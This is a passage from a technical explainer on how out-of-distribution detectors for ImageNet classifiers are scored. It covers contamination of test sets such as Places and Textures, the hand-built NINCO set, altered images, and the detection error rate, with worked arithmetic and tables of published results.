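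If we average SUN and Places first, and then average the result with the other two sets, scenes count once instead of twice. The six detectors in the 2021 comparison stay in the same order, but the lead of MOS, the winner, over KL Matching shrinks from 14.3 points to 10.8.

FPR95 on these sets has fallen a long way since then. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors on iNaturalist, Places and Textures. They left out SUN, so their results can't be averaged over all four sets. The lowest mean over the three sets is 13.9% (1.4% on iNaturalist, 17.8% on Places and 22.4% on Textures). The classifier was DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images. The researchers kept it frozen and trained only a linear layer on ImageNet. EVA02-L, a smaller network whose training also included the much larger ImageNet-21K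 collection, comes second with 15.9%. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K alone, gets 43.3%.

Each of these means uses the best of the 21 detectors for each test set, chosen by its result on that set. For EVA02-L, a different detector was best on each of the three sets. A single detector fixed in advance would do somewhat worse. For this reason, and because SUN is missing, the means are not directly comparable with Huang and Li's 40.0%.

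### Known objects in the test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of the most common OOD test sets for ImageNet for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An image counted as OOD only if it contained no such object, even in the background. By that rule, 59.5% of the Places images were ID, as were 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images.

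These percentages exclude unclear images, which were most common in Places, at 6.7% of its sample. Counting them all as OOD would lower Places' share of ID images to about 56%, and counting them all as ID would raise it to about 62%. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of about five points either way. In all these cases, more than half of Places is contaminated.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways for a known object to get into an OOD test set. In *categorical* contamination, a category in the test set is an ImageNet class or falls under one. For example, Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The corn fields in Places match the ImageNet class "corn". Its ocean pictures mostly show a seashore, and its underwater pictures mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are all ImageNet classes.

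In *incidental* contamination, the category is new but the image still shows a known object. The object may be in the background, like the aeroplane in the sky, or it may be the main subject, because one thing can fit two labels. For example, the "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra's stripes, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class.

Better category lists remove only the first kind. The ViM paper had already dropped the bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled patterns from Textures because they matched ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20.0% of the remaining images. At 120 images per pattern, the check of category names had missed roughly 70% of all the contaminated images in Textures.

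The figure for iNaturalist is probably low because ImageNet has few plant classes and because people who record plants for iNaturalist tend to photograph them close up, so little else appears in the picture.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give no contamination figure for SUN, and it isn't among the eleven test sets of which they released cleaned samples. SUN is very unlikely to be clean, because it shares with Places the hayfield, corn field and ocean categories that the audit singled out. It also has a category for ski slopes, and skis are an ImageNet class. Two other categories that the audit singled out, lagoon and underwater, are only in Places. SUN's contamination could be lower than that of Places or about the same, and finding out would require inspecting the images.

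Test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K have the same problem. ImageNet-21K contains the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and thousands of others, but some of the others show the same objects. This happens because the classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and concepts on separate branches can overlap. For instance, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog breed in the tree, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which have their own ImageNet-1K class. In the five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, 20% to 53% of the images were ID.

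Whether an image is contaminated also depends on the classes the classifier was trained on. A hayfield is a valid OOD image for a network trained without the class "hay". This complicates the experiment in which Huang and Li increased the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, because each added class turns some OOD images into ID ones. In a version with a fixed total of 35,000 training images, the FPR95 of MSP on Places rose from 14.45% to 88.02%. Contamination may account for part of that increase, but it can't account for most of it, because FPR95 also rose by 56.74 points on iNaturalist, which has hardly any contamination.

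### How a better classifier can get a worse score

A contaminated image counts as a false positive when the detector accepts it, even if the classifier named the object correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a strong Vision Transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50. Both are scored with MSP, and both accept 95% of ID images at a threshold of 38%.

One of their images shows a pole beside a desert road. The ViT correctly labels the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its MSP is above the threshold, so the benchmark counts an error. ResNet-50 has no confident prediction and rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct. Another image shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The ViT correctly labels the oranges. ResNet-50 misclassifies the bat as a squirrel monkey, but the benchmark counts a correct rejection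 because the MSP is below the threshold.

The effect on FPR95 is easy to write down. Let $c$ be the contaminated share of the test set, $a$ the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, and $b$ the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. Then

$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

Only $b$ measures what FPR95 is meant to measure. A detector that recognises known objects has a high $a$, and if $c$ is large, this can outweigh a low $b$. Take two invented detectors and the contamination rates from the audit:

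| | Accepted, contaminated images ($a$) | Accepted, truly OOD images ($b$) | FPR95 on Places | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 70% | 10% | 45.7% | 11.5% |
| Weak | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The strong detector is better on both kinds of image. It wins clearly on iNaturalist and loses clearly on Places.

Real classifiers don't seem to have reached that point. In the 2026 results, ResNet-50 has the worst FPR95 on Places (64.9%), and the seven stronger classifiers get between 17.8% and 41.8%. But contamination does raise FPR95 more for stronger classifiers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of MSP fell by 19.6 points with a ViT and by 14.9 points with ResNet-50. They also worry about future models. A known object doesn't harm the scores of today's networks if they fail to recognize it, so a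 future network that did recognize it would appear to be worse.

### FPR95 after cleaning

Contamination can also hide differences between detectors on the same classifier. On the ViT, removing the contaminated Places images lowered FPR95 by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis and 19.6 points for MSP. On Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs in which 57% of the images were ID, the reductions were 33.2 points for Mahalanobis and 25.6 points for MSP.

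Cleaning the Places sample can widen the gap between two detection methods. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP had an FPR95 of 69.4% on the full sample and Mahalanobis had 66.2%, a lead of only about three points for Mahalanobis. On the cleaned sample, MSP had 55.6% and Mahalanobis had 43.8%, a lead of almost twelve points.

Removing the contaminated images does not always lower FPR95 more for Mahalanobis than for MSP. With ResNet-50 on Places, FPR95 fell from 94.1% to 90.2% for Mahalanobis and from 73.1% to 58.2% for MSP. A detector that accepts nearly every image also accepts the truly OOD ones, so removing the contaminated ones barely changes its FPR95.

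Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with EVA02-L and the eleven cleaned samples. Average FPR95 was 22.6% on the eleven full test sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. The change ranged from 0.7 points on iNaturalist to 25.1 points on Species.

Part of that fall may not be due to cleaning. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, and Rozumnyi and colleagues again picked the best of 21 detectors for each one, which makes the results look better, especially when samples are small. The winning detector also changed on seven of the eleven test sets, and some of those changes could be due to chance. The 2023 comparison avoids this problem because it kept the detector and the sample fixed and only removed images. It also found large reductions, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

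### The arithmetic for Places

EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 25.3% on the full Places set with the detector NNGuide, which combines logits with distances to training images. The audit found known objects in 59.5% of the images, so it seems odd that the detector accepted only 25.3% of all the images.

It has to reject many images with known objects. Even if every accepted image were contaminated, the detector would have accepted at most

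$$a \le \frac{0.253}{0.595} = 42.5\%$$

of the contaminated images, and rejected at least 57.5%. In fact it must have rejected more, because some of the accepted images were truly OOD. On the cleaned Places sample, the best of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 9.2%, so NNGuide accepted at least that share of the truly OOD images. Putting $b = 9.2\%$ into the formula gives

$$a \le \frac{0.253 - 0.405 \times 0.092}{0.595} = 36.3\%$$

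Nearly two thirds of the contaminated images were rejected, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID images.

This calculation relies on an estimate from about 400 images. The two papers may also have used slightly different copies of Places, since Bitterwolf and colleagues count 9,822 images and Rozumnyi and colleagues 10,000. Neither issue affects the first bound much. The detector must have rejected more than half of the contaminated images if those images make up more than 50.6% of the set, and the low end of the audit's margin of error is about 54.5%. Even if the 178 additional images were all free of known objects, the estimated share would drop only to 58.4%. The second bound is less certain because the cleaned sample has only 153 images.

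We can also ask what a detector would score if it followed the audit's rule perfectly. Suppose it accepts images with known objects as often as it accepts the validation images, 95% of the time, and rejects everything else. Its FPR95 would be 95% of the contaminated share:

| Test set | Contaminated | FPR95 of the ideal detector | Best FPR95 with EVA02-L, all images | Best FPR95 with EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
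| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

EVA02-L has a lower FPR95 than the ideal detector on all three sets. The difference is 31 points on Places but too small to mean much on iNaturalist. MOS was already below the ideal on Places in 2021, at 49.5%. Averaged over the three sets, the ideal detector's FPR95 would be 27.7%, about twice DINOv3-7B's 13.9%. A detector can get below 27.7% only by rejecting known objects more often than it rejects validation images.

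Rejecting these images is surely wrong when they show a hayfield or a zebra and the classifier was trained to recognize hay and zebras. The pole in the desert is less clear. ImageNet photographs usually show their object prominently, so there is some reason for a detector based on resemblance to ImageNet to reject a landscape with a pole in it, and the answer "pole" may not help a user who wants to know what the picture shows. The audit doesn't report how much of the contamination is of this kind. One could therefore defend a stricter rule, under which an image is ID only if its main subject is an object from a known class, and Places would then have a lower contamination rate. But it would be wrong to read 25.3% as the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts, which was about 9% on the cleaned sample.

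### Mislabelled images on the ID side

The in-distribution data also contains OOD images. Because of labelling errors, some ImageNet validation images show nothing from the 1,000 classes. ReImageNet, which re-annotated all 50,000 validation images, could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found a known object in 962, could not decide on 980, and identified 655 as OOD.

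These 655 images have little effect on FPR95, far less than the errors in Places. With EVA02-L, the best detector rejected 35% of them, about 229 images, at the threshold that rejects 5% of the remaining validation images. If the 655 images had stayed in the ID set, the detector would have rejected 5.4% of the set at that threshold, and an evaluator would have had to lower the threshold slightly to accept 95% again.

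### NINCO and image-by-image checking

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD test set requires looking at every image, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem the test set is supposed to pose. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and later work uses it as a hard test set close to ImageNet.

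More than half of their candidate classes came from Species, and the rest came from collections of food, indoor objects and scenes, among others, and from new searches of iNaturalist and photo sites. They compared each candidate with WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. ImageNet classes often have several keywords, and a candidate had to fall outside all of them. The northern elephant seal passed because it isn't a sea lion, but the Sumatran orangutan failed. The scientific name listed for ImageNet's orangutan class refers only to the Bornean species, but another of the class's keywords is "orangutan", so a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan might well belong to the class.

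Then they went through the images of each class one at a time. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images without the OOD object itself, since iNaturalist users often photograph tracks or remains. The researchers did this themselves instead of hiring annotators, so that they could look up difficult cases and decide them consistently.

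The annotators saw a ViT's top five predictions next to each image, because nobody remembers 1,000 classes perfectly. This may have introduced a slight bias. Known objects that the ViT recognised were easier to catch than ones it missed, so any contamination left in NINCO probably consists of objects that ViTs overlook, and these do not count against a ViT's score. The effect is likely to be small, because the annotators inspected every image by eye.

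The 64 classes are not a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter, and the paper points out that no such sample is possible. It recommends averaging FPR95 over classes, so that a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. It also recommends publishing the results for each class, so that a reader who cares about marine animals can look at those results separately. The older benchmark's average over four datasets doesn't allow this, and its weights depend on which datasets happened to be available.

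Even a test set with clean images can overlap with a network's extra training data. Of the 64 NINCO classes, 55 overlap with classes in ImageNet-21K, so a network trained on ImageNet-21K has already seen similar labeled images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such networks gained more on those 55 classes than on the other nine and found no substantial difference, though nine classes is a small sample for this comparison.

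The NINCO paper also provides 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black images, coloured stripes and noise. Any detector should reject these, and the paper suggests counting a test as failed if FPR95 exceeds 10%. Many detectors fail, including Mahalanobis and ViM, which each failed several of the tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On the ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, both accepted every black, white and grey image. A camera with its lens covered produces that kind of picture, and none of the four photographic test sets would reveal the problem.

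OpenOOD v1.5 keeps iNaturalist and Textures from the 2021 benchmark but replaces SUN and Places with OpenImage-O. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 images that human annotators individually judged to be OOD, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 4.9% of their sample. The change removes both the double counting of scenes and the most contaminated of the four sets, but it leaves in Textures, where about one in four sampled images contains known objects.

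## Why FPR95 fits new classes but not altered images of known classes

The test sets in the previous section are all meant to show classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. A classifier in use also receives blurred photographs, drawings and pictures from unfamiliar cameras, and many of these show classes it knows. Researchers have collected plenty of such images that could be added to the evaluation, but accepting one counts as a mistake under FPR95 only if someone has already decided that the detector should reject it.

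### Where the labels come from

The formula for FPR95 leaves open how to divide the images into those the detector should accept and those it should reject.

With new classes, the division is simple. Let $y$ be the true class of an image and $\hat{y}(x)$ the class that the classifier predicts. If $y$ is not one of the training classes, then $\hat{y}(x) \ne y$ whatever the classifier answers. An evaluator can therefore put a whole dataset of new classes into the reject group without looking at a single prediction. The labels are also the same for every classifier trained on those classes, and they suit both new-class detection and failure detection. (Contaminated images break the premise, since a classifier can be right about the hay in a hayfield.)

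With altered images, $y$ is one of the training classes, so the classifier can be right. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured how often classifiers are right on four collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered much as the originals were, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, graffiti, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified. The two classifiers below are an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, a model that is trained on captioned pictures and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.

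| Test set | ResNet-50, accuracy | CLIP-ResNet50, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Only ImageNet-A with ResNet-50 behaves like a set of new classes, and only because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. CLIP gets more than a fifth of the same images right. For the other pairings of dataset and classifier, knowing which dataset an image came from is not enough to tell whether the prediction is wrong, and one classifier can get an image right that another gets wrong.

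The amount of alteration also matters. Zhu and colleagues see no reason to reject a photograph with a little random noise added, because the classifier can still handle it. With enough noise, any classifier fails. A dataset label such as "noisy images" covers both cases.

### A thousand sketches

Suppose that a classifier sees 1,000 sketches of known classes and gets 400 right. A detector rejects exactly the 600 that the classifier gets wrong. How good is the detector? There are three defensible answers, depending on which sketches it was supposed to reject:

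| Rule | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject every sketch | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | – |
| Accept every sketch | – | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Reject only the errors | 0 of 600 | 0 of 400 |

The scores, the threshold and the 1,000 decisions are the same in every row. If the detector should reject every sketch, its FPR is 40%. If it should accept every sketch, no sketch can be a false positive, and the detector wrongly rejects 60% of them. If it should reject only the errors, all its decisions are correct.

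The rules also rank detectors differently. A detector that rejects all 1,000 sketches gets a perfect score under reject-all, even though the user loses 400 correct answers, while one that accepts them all gets a perfect score under accept-all, even though the user receives 600 wrong answers.

If a better classifier gets 700 sketches right and the detector again rejects exactly the errors, the user is better off, but the FPR under reject-all rises from 40% to 70%.

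In general, let $q$ be the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, $r$ the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts, and $w$ the share of misclassified images that it accepts. The reject-all FPR is

$$\text{FPR} = q\,r + (1-q)\,w$$

This is the same formula as for a contaminated test set, with accuracy in place of the contaminated share. A detector that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one has $r = 1$ and $w = 0$, so its FPR equals the classifier's accuracy.

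The CLIP results look much like the invented example. Averly and Chao used MSP as the detector, set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary validation images, and measured the share of altered images accepted. Here are their results for ResNet-50 and three CLIP models of increasing accuracy:

| Classifier | Sketch, accuracy | Sketch, accepted | ImageNet-R, accuracy | ImageNet-R, accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
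| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 35.5% | 78.4% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 48.2% | 83.7% | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reading the "accepted" columns as FPR95 ranks ResNet-50 first and the most accurate model last. But on ImageNet-R, the answers a user gets for accepted images are right more often with CLIP-ViT-L/14 than with ResNet-50. CLIP-ViT-L/14 misclassifies 12.3% of the images. Even if the detector accepted all of those, 83.8% of the images would be both accepted and correctly classified, so at least 87% of the accepted answers are right. With ResNet-50, at most 36.2% of the images can be both accepted and correctly classified, so at most 51% of the accepted answers are right.

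A more accurate classifier can have a lower FPR. Averly and Chao also tested five classifiers other than CLIP, including ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, as accuracy rose from 33.1% to 44.0% across these classifiers, the share of images accepted fell from 84.5% to 54.2%. Their detector scores must therefore have differed in $r$ or $w$ too, so one can't correct a reject-all FPR by guessing at the effect of accuracy. Two classifiers can have the same FPR, one because it recognises many sketches and the other because it is confidently wrong about them.

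### Three rules in published work

All three rules have supporters, and each makes sense for some purpose.

Generalized ODIN, a 2020 successor to ODIN, follows the reject-all rule. It changes the classifier's final layer to split the output into separate scores for new classes and for altered images. It was tested on DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. Averly and Chao point out that rejecting every altered image while accepting every ordinary one assumes a classifier that is always wrong on altered images and always right on ordinary ones. Real classifiers get some altered images right and some ordinary ones wrong.

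Full-spectrum detection follows the accept-all rule, so altered images of known classes count as ID and only new classes count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and a detector that rejects altered images wastes any ability the classifier has to handle them. The first reason is strong if the aim is to find new classes, since a blurred dog is of no use to someone collecting examples of new animals. The second is weaker because it applies only to altered images the classifier gets right. In Averly and Chao's terms, using accept-all means assuming that the classifier is never wrong on known classes.

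OpenOOD v1.5 shows how much this rule changes the results. The full-spectrum benchmark adds three kinds of image to the ID side: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. The OOD images stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points on NINCO and SSB-hard, the two harder OOD sets in the benchmark. These are the results for four of the detectors:

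| Detector | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | −15.2 |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | −12.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | −10.3 |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | −6.7 |

SHE scores an image by comparing its features with those of training images. The order of the four detectors reverses, although some of them differ by only about a point or less. MOS, which had the smallest drop of all the detectors compared, goes from last of these four to first. Zhang and colleagues credit its two-level system of classes and groups. The drops are smaller but still considerable on the easier OOD sets, where MSP, for example, falls from 85.2% to 72.3%.

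Zhang and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign that detectors are sensitive to changes that leave the class intact, but the classifier is also less accurate on the altered images. The ResNet-50 in the benchmark correctly classifies 76.2% of the ordinary ID images but only 54.4% of the enlarged ID set, so it misclassifies nearly half of the images that the detector is supposed to accept. A detector that gives these misclassified images low scores gets a lower AUROC, even if rejecting them would have protected a user from wrong answers. The full-spectrum AUROC doesn't distinguish between rejecting these images and rejecting altered images that the classifier gets right.

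Changing how the classifier is trained can improve both accuracy and OOD detection. Training with AugMix, which blends altered versions of each photograph, raised accuracy on the enlarged ID set from 54.4% to 57.5% and the AUROC of SHE on the harder OOD sets from 61.2% to 69.7%. The AUROC of MSP rose by only 2.4 points.

Accept-all is more complicated with FPR95 than with AUROC, because the added images move the threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP with ResNet-50 accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images, so the TPR on an ID set with equal numbers of both would be only about 83%. The evaluator would have to lower the threshold to accept 95% of the mixture, which would let more OOD images through. How far the threshold has to fall depends on the proportion of ImageNet-R images in the mixture, which the benchmark's designers choose.

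Zhu et al. and Averly and Chao both follow the reject-errors rule, which turns the task into failure detection. The evaluator labels each image by checking whether the classifier's prediction matches the true class, so there is no need to decide how blurred a photograph must be before it counts as OOD.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, object that this gives each model its own criteria for rejection, even on the same dataset. With the classifiers in the first table, 75.9% of the sketches belong in the reject group for ResNet-50 and 64.5% for CLIP-ResNet50. The two FPRs are therefore measured on different sets of images, so comparing them isn't straightforward. This seems unavoidable for failure detection, because whether an answer is safe to use depends on the model that gave it. The objection is stronger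 when nobody intends to use the classifier's answers.

### Misclassified images on the ID side

The conventional evaluation contains no altered images, but it does include images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.18% of ordinary ID images in OpenOOD's test. At that rate, it would classify about 38,090 of the 50,000 images in the full ImageNet validation set correctly and 11,910 incorrectly. All 50,000 are ID images, so the detector is supposed to accept them whether or not the classifier gets them right.

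To see how much this can matter, imagine a detector that scores every correctly classified image above every misclassified one, and gives new-class images the same distribution of scores as the misclassified ones. A threshold between the two groups would reject every wrong answer and no correct ones. But a TPR of 95% allows the detector to reject only 2,500 ID images, so the threshold falls among the misclassified images, and the detector accepts the other 9,410 of them, or 79%. It also accepts 79% of the new-class images, because their scores have the same distribution. Its FPR95 is therefore 79%, even though it can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If only the correctly classified images count as ID, its FPR95 is zero.

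Zhu and colleagues call this a defect of the conventional evaluation because it rewards a detector for giving high scores to misclassified images. They are right about failure detection, but the conventional rule is defensible for new-class detection, since a violin that the classifier mistakes for a cello still belongs to a known class.

To show the effect on real detectors, they compared MSP with GradNorm on a ResNet-50, averaging over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. On the same OOD images, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

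Removing misclassified images from the ID set can change the threshold, which is the 5th percentile of the ID scores. If a detector gives these images low scores, removing them raises the threshold, and the detector rejects more new-class images. If their scores are spread evenly among the others, removing them changes the threshold very little.

Averly and Chao measured this for the same two detectors on ResNet-50. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified validation images, MSP accepted 61.7% of the misclassified ones and GradNorm accepted 89.6%. In numbers of images, this gives roughly:

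| | Correctly classified, rejected | Misclassified, rejected | All rejected | Share of 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 1,900 | 4,560 | 6,460 | 12.9% |
| GradNorm | 1,900 | 1,240 | 3,140 | 6.3% |

At the conventional threshold, each detector rejects 2,500 validation images. If only correctly classified images count as ID, MSP's threshold rises from the 5th percentile of all validation scores to about the 13th, while GradNorm's rises only to about the 6th. MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores, which probably also contributed to its large fall in the full-spectrum benchmark, where many misclassified images are added to the ID side.

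However, Averly and Chao's results do not show MSP overtaking GradNorm. Averaging their figures over the same four datasets gives:

| FPR95 on four datasets | All validation images as ID | Only correctly classified images as ID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 64.8% | 42.2% |
| GradNorm | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| MSP minus GradNorm | 28.4 points | 9.3 points |

The starting gap of 28.4 points is close to the 27.54% that Zhu and colleagues report, which suggests that their percentages are also differences in points. Removing the errors closes about two thirds of the gap, but GradNorm stays ahead. For MSP to go from 27.54 points behind to 16.55 points ahead, its FPR95 would have to fall by at least 44 points, unless GradNorm's rose. In Averly and Chao's test, it fell by about 22.5. Small differences in the test images (for example, Averly and Chao used only a third of Textures) are unlikely to explain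 this difference.

One possible reason is the choice of images used to set the threshold. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used correctly classified *training* images. A network tends to be more confident about images it was trained on, so this would raise MSP's threshold further and lower its FPR95. But their description of the comparison with GradNorm mentions validation images, so this is only a guess. It is safer to conclude that a large part of GradNorm's lead over MSP on this benchmark comes from counting misclassified images as ID, though it is uncertain whether the lead disappears altogether.

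The lower FPR95 also has a drawback, because MSP now rejects about 6,460 validation images instead of 2,500. Averly and Chao note that the classifier gets most of the additional rejected images wrong, so a user who wants to avoid wrong answers loses little. But someone searching for new classes would have to sort through about 4,000 more photographs of familiar ones.

Removing misclassified images from the ID side also follows only half of the rule that a detector should reject the classifier's errors. In the comparison of MSP with GradNorm, those images no longer affect FPR95, so the detector gets no credit for rejecting them. Later measures give it that credit by putting the images in the reject group.

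### When the alteration itself is the target

FPR95 can validly be calculated for any division of images into two groups. If a detector is meant to notice that images have changed, every altered image belongs in the reject group, whether or not a classifier would have recognised it. An image's dataset then determines whether it should be rejected, as it does with new classes.

Viviers and colleagues, for example, want to detect sensor faults and other changes in image quality, which in some specialised imaging applications can mean that the system has failed. Their detector, CovariateFlow, uses no classifier. It separates each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blurring removes, then learns which fine detail normally accompanies which blurred image. It does this with a normalising flow, a type of neural network that can calculate the exact probability density of an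 input.

Probability alone was a poor score because it rated blurred images as highly probable, although it detected added noise well. A second score, based on how sharply the log-probability changes when the pixels change, detected blur well but noise poorly. CovariateFlow therefore measures how many standard deviations each score lies from its average on the training data and adds the two distances, so an unusually high probability also counts as a sign that an image is out of distribution.

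Viviers and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against 19 types of corruption, at five severity levels each. The average AUROC was 74.9% and the average FPR95 was 61.7%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with 15 types of corruption, the results were 72.3% and 60.1%. These results are modest, but better than those of the other generative models compared. If clean images are the positive class, an FPR95 of about 60% means that about 60% of the corrupted images pass as clean. FPR95 counts all of these as errors, even when a classifier could still identify the objects in them.

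The ID and OOD labels are not clear-cut, because some ID images are already dark or slightly blurred, and a mild artificial corruption may leave an image well within that range. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 65.9% at the lowest corruption severity and 81.7% at the highest. Detection may be harder at low severity partly because ID and corrupted images overlap, in which case no detector could reach an FPR95 near zero.

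Gabetni and colleagues (May 2026) also aim to detect the change itself. They argue that a gradual change in sensor, medical or financial data can be a warning that predictions are about to become unreliable, and that recognising AI-generated images often depends on small statistical differences. Their method starts with an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and altered images. It marks those farthest from known ID images as altered, repeatedly adds their neighbours to that group, and then trains a small classifier on the result.

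The method's FPR95 averaged 8.5% over subtle and severe alterations of ImageNet, compared with 26.6% for the best competing method of the same kind. It has an advantage over CovariateFlow and the detectors in OpenOOD because it learns from examples of the change it has to detect. In the main experiments, altered images made up half of the unlabelled mixture.

One of the test sets, GenImage, contains AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes. A classifier may well label a generated cat correctly, but someone looking for forgeries would still want the picture rejected.

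Another test set is ImageNet-V2. A detector that flagged every image in it would do what Gabetni and colleagues want, and would be useful as a warning that the source of the photographs had changed. But if it were used to decide which of ResNet-50's answers reached a user, it would withhold all of them, including the 72.4% that are correct.

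## Measures that ask whether the classifier is right

Each test image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the classifier labels it correctly and whether the detector accepts it. Several research teams have built measures from the number of images in each group. The measures differ in where they set the threshold and how they combine the counts, and either choice can change which detector scores best.

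### The detection error rate

Zhu and colleagues add up the mistakes and divide by the number of images. Let $TP$ and $FN$ be the right answers that the detector accepts and rejects, and $FP$ and $TN$ the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The detection error rate is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{FN + FP}{TP + FN + FP + TN}$$

Suppose again that there are 1,000 sketches and the classifier gets 400 right. If the detector accepts 320 of those 400 and 200 of the other 600, it makes 280 mistakes, because it rejects 80 sketches the classifier got right and accepts 200 it got wrong. The DER is therefore 28%. Accepting every sketch would give a DER of 60%, and rejecting every sketch would give 40%.

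The threshold comes from the ImageNet training images that the classifier labels correctly. For DER95, 95% of these images score above the threshold, and for DER99, 99% do. The same threshold then applies to every test set.

On a dataset of new classes no answer can be right, so $TP$ and $FN$ are both zero and

$$\text{DER} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \text{FPR}$$

The DER95 on iNaturalist is therefore a false positive rate that differs from FPR95 only in how its threshold is chosen. Contamination affects it in the same way, because Zhu and colleagues count every answer on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as wrong.

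### Nine detectors on 45 classifiers

Zhu and colleagues tested nine post-hoc detectors on 45 classifiers. They used eight test sets, four with new classes (the four above) and four with known classes: the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They conclude that no method consistently beats MSP by a significant margin. These are the averages over the eight sets for six of the detectors, with DER99 first and DER95 second (in %, lower is better):

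| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 31.8 / 21.8 | 31.6 / 22.1 | 25.9 / 23.1 |
| KL Matching | 36.5 / 23.1 | 34.4 / 21.8 | 25.8 / 22.2 |
| ReAct | 33.7 / 21.2 | 34.8 / 20.9 | 28.5 / 25.9 |
| Energy | 34.1 / 21.3 | 39.6 / 25.0 | 32.4 / 28.8 |
| ViM | 68.3 / 57.6 | 46.7 / 29.2 | 25.7 / 21.6 |
| GradNorm | 52.6 / 39.8 | 48.4 / 37.3 | 59.9 / 60.1 |

VGG19 and ResNet-50 are older convolutional networks, and Swin-B is a transformer. MSP has the best DER99 of all nine detectors on VGG19 and ResNet-50, and trails ViM by 0.14 points on Swin-B. Its DER95 is slightly worse than ReAct's on VGG19 and ResNet-50, and 1.5 points worse than ViM's on Swin-B.

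The paper understates how far MSP lags where it isn't the best, describing the gap as small. On SENet154, another convolutional network, MSP has a DER99 of 28.7%, compared with 23.8% for ViM. On another classifier in the same tables, MSP has 33.8% and Mahalanobis has 25.0%.

MSP does perform consistently across classifiers. Averaged over the eight classifiers with full results in the tables, its DER99 is 31.5%, almost the same as KL Matching's 31.6%, and the next best detector, ReAct, has 36.6%. KL Matching has the lower average DER95, at 22.5% against MSP's 23.4%. Both detectors use only the softmax probabilities, and neither fails badly on any of the eight networks, whereas ViM does on some. ViM's DER99 on iNaturalist is 1.0% with Swin-B and 98.9% with VGG19, so a user who picked it from the Swin-B results and ran it on VGG19 would accept nearly every unlisted species.

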